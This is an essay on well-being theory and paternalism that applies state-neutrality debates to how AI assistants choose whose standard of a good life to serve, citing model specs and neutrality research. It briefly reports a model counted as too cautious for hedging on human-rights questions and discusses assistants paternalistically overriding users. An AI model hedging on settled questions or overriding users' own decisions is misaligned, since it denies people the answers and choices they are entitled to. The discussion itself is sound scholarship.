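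### Goods that leave their owners cold

A person can have everything on a list of objective goods and care about none of it. Heathwood's Ira, who kept up friendships that gave him nothing, was an example. Scanlon considers a misanthrope who cares nothing for friends, although some people are devoted to him. He may benefit from their help, but he misses the good of friendship itself because he isn't friends with anyone. Philosophers use the term "alienation" for this problem, in which a theory's account of a person's good seems disconnected from that person.

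Badhwar accepts that relationships, achievement and beauty become part of your well-being only if you enjoy them, find them fulfilling or favour them in some other way. But your approval isn't enough, because someone who delights in worthless or vicious aims still lacks well-being.

Even the value of health may depend on a person's experiences and aims. Scanlon asks us to imagine a woman with a diseased organ who dies in an accident before the disease has affected how she feels or anything she is trying to do. It isn't clear that the disease made her life worse. This hardly matters to a health minister, since most serious illnesses affect people's experiences or plans. It matters more for culture and learning, because many people are indifferent to them.

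Badhwar's condition makes a list more plausible but harder to measure. Officials can count how many people have a degree, but to know how many benefit from their learning, they would have to ask whether those people value it. Measuring opportunities instead avoids part of this problem. If a town offers evening classes in medieval history, people with no interest in the subject can stay at home. But this doesn't work for a compulsory 36-hour week, because Tom can't decline the free afternoon it gives him.

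Critics also object that lists encourage paternalism, because officials who believe they know what is good for people may impose it on them. Badhwar answers that a theory of well-being doesn't by itself require anyone to promote other people's good. She adds that imposing a good is usually self-defeating, since people benefit only if they come to value it. Will Kymlicka, a defender of neutrality whom Lowry discusses, similarly writes that "no life goes better by being led from the outside". But Kymlicka admits that the state could sometimes get people to try an activity for the wrong reasons in the hope that they will later see its value. A child who practises the piano for pocket money may come to love it, so the self-defeat argument doesn't rule out all pressure.

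Hersch goes further and says that any policy meant to improve people's well-being is to some degree paternalistic. This may not be a decisive objection, since most people accept seat-belt laws, but a list can also support much more intrusive laws. In 2010 France banned face coverings in public places. Hersch points out that the ban could be seen as good for Muslim women on some objective lists and bad for them on some preference theories. A minister whose list included independence from religious custom would have an argument for the ban that many of these women would reject. Governments can limit this danger by using lists to decide what to provide, and by requiring a separate, stronger justification before forcing anyone to accept it.

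### Lists written with citizens

Citizens might find a list less alien if they helped to write it. Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* proposes three rules for researchers whose measures depend on value judgements. They should state those judgements openly, check whether their results hold under different views of well-being, and, if the results don't hold, let the people affected choose the measure. Measures of child well-being may pass the check, because conditions that help children grow up happy, healthy and well connected to others are good on all the major theories. National measures often fail it. Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that a high income improves how people judge their lives but not how they feel, so whether economic growth appears to help people depends on which of the two a government measures.

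Alexandrova's example of consultation is an inquiry called "What matters to you?", which Britain's Office for National Statistics ran between 2010 and 2012. It began with a public debate that drew about 34,000 responses. The office then published a proposed set of measures and asked whether the set was complete, whether each part had the right scope, and whether the balance between objective and subjective measures was about right. People answered through an online questionnaire, which the office advertised on its website, by letter and at public events.

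The resulting measure included happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, along with objective indicators such as life expectancy and educational achievement. Alexandrova says the office settled the experts' debates by including as many items as was practical and letting the public vet them. According to What Works Wellbeing (2019), a British research centre, the framework had 41 indicators in ten areas by 2019, including relationships, health, personal finance, the environment and people's own assessments of their lives.

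Including almost everything is a good way to settle a dispute about which items belong on the list, but it doesn't settle how much weight each item should get. The office didn't ask people how much health they would give up for a better environment. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not have been typical, and in the later stage they commented on a draft that officials had written.

Alexandrova would go further and hold deliberative polls. Well-being scholars, the researchers who measure it, policy-makers and a representative sample of the people affected would compare several definitions of well-being and try to agree on one. She concedes that this would be expensive and might not produce anything useful, but thinks it would be wrong not to try. She and the economist Mark Fabian have taken a similar approach with Turn2us, a British charity, working with people who have lived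 through financial hardship to develop an account of what it means to thrive in it. That account is for one charity and the people it helps, so they didn't have to settle how a whole country should weigh health against income.

Consultation doesn't remove the need for theory either. In *Wellbeing public policy needs more theory*, Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2024) support focusing policy on well-being but argue that a lack of theory makes the evidence for it deficient. Citizens can tell officials that relationships matter to them, but someone still has to explain what makes relationships go well and whether a shorter working week would help.

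Kymlicka's worry about public debates over the good also applies to these exercises. Dominant groups have shaped the language a society uses to discuss what is valuable, so minorities often have to describe their practices in terms that don't fit. In a deliberative poll, Miriam might win support for free Friday afternoons by calling them rest or time with the community. Officials could then add "rest" to the list and conclude that a free Tuesday would do just as well. A representative sample would contain few people who could explain why it wouldn't, and those few would have to persuade everyone else.

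## Whose standard an AI system should use

Suppose the workshop lets each worker choose between 40 and 36 hours, and Tom asks an AI assistant which he should pick. He mentions that he would enjoy the free time on Fridays and that he is trying to master a craft. If the assistant recommends 36 hours because he would be happier, it is applying Rosa's standard, and if it recommends 40 because of the craft, it is applying Tom's. It could also set out the considerations and let him decide, though that suits people who like to work things out for themselves more than it suits people who want an answer.

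The kind of help Tom gets depends largely on choices the developer made before he typed anything. Developers commonly have people rank a model's answers, then train it to give more of the kind ranked highly. They also write documents describing how the model should behave and use them in training. The rankings and documents help determine what counts as helping Tom and everyone else who uses the system. More than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, according to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026).

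### What people click on and what they want

A developer could try to avoid choosing a standard by relying on users' behaviour. Social media companies do this when they rank posts by how likely each user is to click, reply or share. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the top tweets from each person's personalised timeline, along with the latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Each user then rated both sets and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

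Users judged that 62 per cent of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger, against 52 per cent of those in the chronological timeline. For hostility towards the other political side, it was 46 against 38 per cent. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choices of political tweets. Re-ranking the tweets by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but it might also have shown people less from the other side.

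This is good evidence that ranking by engagement can show people political material they say they don't want. It is weaker evidence about their well-being, because saying you don't want more tweets like this one is very different from having a view about what makes your life go well, and the study didn't follow people to see how their lives went. The study also covers only one company's algorithm in early 2023, and a system that ranks posts works differently from one that gives advice.

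Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Full-Stack Alignment* how such gaps arise. A user wants meaningful connection, but the ranking system has only engagement figures. Managers turn those figures into a count of daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. At each step someone acts reasonably on the number they have, but that number reflects less of what the user wanted.

### Approximating neutrality

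A developer might instead try to build a system that takes no side. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no developer can fully succeed. Neutrality affirms values such as tolerance. An answer halfway between left and right is still a political position, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Developers also train models on text and human ratings that contain biases. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a model can be balanced on average and still lean one way in a particular conversation. Fisher and colleagues add that it is hard to check whether anything is neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know its makers' intentions.

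Fisher and colleagues have a strong case against a system with no values behind it, but a weaker one against a system that treats people's views even-handedly. The point about silence concerns effects, and most political philosophers who defend neutrality gave up on neutral effects long ago. Something can be neutral even if nobody can verify that it is, and a system can treat rival views equally without sitting at the midpoint between them. Fisher and colleagues also allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for anyone who accepts that it depends on values such as tolerance.

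Their practical proposal doesn't depend on neutrality being strictly impossible. They take from Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and describe eight ways to approximate it. The table applies each one to a user's question about whether the law should limit the working week to 36 hours.

| Technique | What happens | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | Usefulness, and the user's control over what they can find out |
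| Avoidance | It describes the present law without assessing the proposal | Clarity and user control; the present figure may also look like a recommendation |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Clarity and some safety, since answers get long and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | Fairness and some safety, since a biased answer can do harm despite its label |
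| Uniform neutrality | It gives everybody much the same answer | Personalisation and user control |
| Reflective neutrality | It gives each user an answer that matches their own leanings | Fairness and some safety, since it may entrench what people already think |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's general leanings | Fairness and some safety, since the leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different developers offer systems with different leanings | Clarity and some safety, since systems contradict one another and some may spread misinformation |

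A developer can't adopt all of these at once. Uniform neutrality gives Rosa and Tom the same answer about the working week, while reflective neutrality gives them different answers that match what each already believes. A government has a similar problem when it chooses between a single list of goods and each citizen's own standard. But a legislature has to set one default week for both Rosa and Tom, whereas an AI system can give them different answers.

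Someone also has to decide which questions call for balance. Fisher and colleagues tested several models, all now old, on questions about voting, human rights, political opinions and conspiracy theories. They decided in advance that questions about rights in the UN's human rights declaration needed a direct answer and that questions about disputed policies needed several views. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, labelled the responses, and when two people checked a sample, the agreement rate was 75 per cent. GPT-4o gave several views on 99.3 per cent of the political opinion questions, as the researchers wanted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8 per cent of the human rights questions, which the researchers counted as too cautious. Most people would probably agree with the researchers about human rights, but a system that treats a right as settled has taken a side against those who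 reject it.

Political neutrality also covers only a small part of what people ask about. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75 per cent of US conversations with Anthropic's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01 per cent included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Tom's question about his hours isn't political in this sense. A system could be completely balanced about elections and still nudge everyone who asks about work to choose more leisure.

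### Modelling what people value

Perhaps a system could help Tom by his own standard if it had a better picture of that standard. Edelman and colleagues think developers now rely on two poor pictures, the first of which is preferences. A ranking of options shows that someone put career ahead of relationships, but not whether they did so out of ambition or because of social pressure. Laundering the preferences to remove distortions requires an outside judgement about what counts as a distortion, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also implies.

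The second is plain text, such as an instruction to "be helpful". Suppose a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving them helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the ideas without the answers does some of each. The instruction doesn't settle which of these is helpful. Plain text can also contain slogans. Someone who writes "family values" may be describing what matters in their life or declaring which political side they are on.

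Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without saying which values people should have. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how you can build a sentence but not what you can talk about. Their main example is a method by Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what people would pay attention to in choosing a response, for instance whether it is kind or supportive, rather than asking for a verdict. On this account, values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental".

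For Tom, such a system would need to know what he focuses on at the bench and why. He may stay late because he wants each joint to be cleaner than the last, which is a value, or because the other craftsmen do, which may only be social pressure. Haybron and Tiberius draw a similar distinction between personal welfare values and passing wants, though the values here also include ones that concern other people. An interview can draw out Tom's reasons, which neither his overtime record nor a satisfaction score would contain.

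The grammar is less neutral than the comparison suggests. Edelman and colleagues give "follow Biblical teachings" as an example of the ideological blanket statements that free-text answers may contain. But Miriam might say that she keeps the Sabbath because God commands it, and mean it. If the interviewer presses her for something more personal, she may talk about rest and closeness to her family, and the system will have a clear record of something she cares about less. Edelman and colleagues could reply that obedience to God is itself a criterion she uses in choosing, not a means to something else. That would be fair to her, but the interviewer would then have to tell sincere obedience from a slogan that may use the same words.

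Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think that work on AI safety has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness, and that a system can be harmless without doing anyone much good. They want AI systems to actively support human flourishing while remaining safe, which they call positive alignment. Research on flourishing covers health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, and they accept that what makes up flourishing varies between people and cultures.

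Laukkonen and colleagues try to avoid paternalism by letting users decide what the system should aim at. One person may want a system that simply follows instructions, while another may authorise one to hold them to their long-term goals. They call the second arrangement "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. A system that offers consented guidance must identify a user's higher-order goals, detect when a request conflicts with them, and determine what the user has authorised it to do about the conflict.

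The last part can be hard. Suppose Rosa tells her assistant on Monday to turn down any overtime, because she always regrets it. On Friday morning her manager offers her a shift, and she tells the assistant to accept. If the assistant treats Monday's instruction as binding, it overrules what she now says she wants. If Friday's instruction cancels Monday's, the earlier one had no effect on the one occasion she needed it. She could settle this in advance by saying how firmly to hold her to the plan, but few people will think to do that, and the developer's default will apply to everyone else.

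The two proposals therefore require a system to know different things. For Edelman and colleagues, it must know which of Tom's reasons express his values, and for Laukkonen and colleagues, it must know what role he has given it in pursuing them. A system could identify Tom's values correctly and still overstep, as an official would by acting on those values without asking him. It could also have his full consent but misunderstand what he cares about. Both proposals are at an early stage. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few existing implementations.

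Learning about people through conversation has another difficulty. Edelman and colleagues argue that when a system relies on free text, a long exchange makes it hard to distinguish what a user would have said unprompted from what the model suggested and the user accepted. If an assistant keeps describing Tom's free Fridays as "balance", he may start to use the word himself. An interviewer that looks for thick values could influence him in the same way.

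### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that organise the guidance: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. For OpenAI, the foundation is faithfulness, which it explains as helping people pursue what matters to them.

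*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to Tom, which is about the gap between what people ask for and what they would want on reflection. OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism, but it doesn't want models to follow instructions only literally or aim for immediate approval either. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

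Haybron and Tiberius justify a policy partly by what a moderately reflective citizen would accept. OpenAI is more cautious about using reflection, and lets the model encourage users to reflect but not do it for them. This fits Groll's point that when a decision is yours, someone who correctly predicts your wishes still hasn't let you make it. It also means the model's errors do less harm, because a user who disagrees with a suggestion can ignore it.

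OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, published before the revision, gives the company's reason for having its models defer to instructions. The company aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

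OpenAI still makes some of these judgements. Users can direct the model only within limits set by OpenAI and by the developers who build on it, and OpenAI's safety limits are firm. OpenAI also wants models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is a view about what is good for people, though one most users will welcome, and it closely resembles the ideal of self-determination behind some arguments for state neutrality. Someone with good reasons for wanting to be told what to do may not benefit from a system that keeps asking them to decide.

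On disputed questions, OpenAI's default is closer to uniform neutrality than to reflective neutrality. Models should approach questions objectively. They may take a particular perspective if a user or developer explicitly asks, but shouldn't adopt one because they think the user wants to hear it. Miriam can therefore get advice from within her religious tradition by asking for it. If she doesn't ask, the model may use what it knows about her to understand what she is trying to do, but shouldn't assume she wants every question answered from that standpoint. Her aim and her perspective will sometimes be hard to separate, as when she asks how to spend a free afternoon and her faith is part of both.

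Anthropic has a comparable document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, which it makes the final authority on its vision for Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the document a crucial part of training. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks OpenAI's October revision widened the difference. OpenAI removed passages about loving humanity and being curious, which it called style guidance, and he thinks the removal was a mistake.

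In the version of Claude's constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy. But Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term well-being, as well as their immediate interests. To do this without imposing a personal idea of the good, Claude should draw on what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life. Anthropic treats flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as harmful, objects to moralising and paternalism, and sees honesty, real connection and support for a person's growth as signs of care.

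This is close to a shared list of goods and has the same strengths and weaknesses. It gives Claude some guidance when a lonely user asks only for more conversation, which a rule of pure deference wouldn't. But it also applies a common view of the good life to people who may not hold it. A contented hermit could object that solitude isn't a problem anyone needs to help with. Anthropic's test for when users may rely on Claude is more deferential, because it asks whether the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who only wants working code may not want to learn programming, and Claude needn't teach them.

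Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution is a reliable guide to how models behave. OpenAI accepts that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic accepts that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution's ideals.

### Companies and governments

A developer, like a government, chooses a standard that will affect a great many people who disagree about what makes a life go well. It can't avoid the choice by doing nothing, because an untuned model has leanings too. Fisher and colleagues take their definitions of neutrality from writing about the state and argue that the principles also apply to private developers. Nussbaum's worry about expressive subordination partly applies as well. If an assistant keeps treating Miriam's observance as a lifestyle preference, she may reasonably feel that its makers don't take her view of her life seriously, though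 the insult is milder than one from her own government.

The comparison fails because Tom can stop using an assistant he dislikes, but he can't opt out of a law on working hours. A company can't fine him for ignoring its advice or tax him to pay for someone else's way of life. Arguments for neutrality that depend on coercion or on the fair use of public money are therefore much weaker when applied to a company. Fisher and colleagues point out that American companies also have free speech rights. A developer could openly offer an assistant for observant Jews or for ambitious craftsmen, whereas a state that adopted either outlook for everyone would wrong the rest of its citizens.

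The value of being free to switch AI systems depends on the alternatives. Fisher and colleagues, citing earlier studies, wrote in 2025 that most models had a liberal bias and that openness about such biases was not common practice. A user who switched might therefore not get a different standard, or know whether they had. Switching is also harder once an assistant has learned a lot about the user. The freedom to switch doesn't help people affected by decisions that others make with AI. If Tom's manager uses a system to set the rota, Tom can't switch to another one.

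A company lacks democratic authority as well as coercive power. Voters can remove a minister who ranks leisure above craft, but Tom has no vote on how OpenAI or Anthropic describes a good answer. Companies also have their own interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since superseded, listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of the company's aims. That is a normal aim for a business, but an assistant that avoids a subject to protect the company isn't being neutral for the user's sake.
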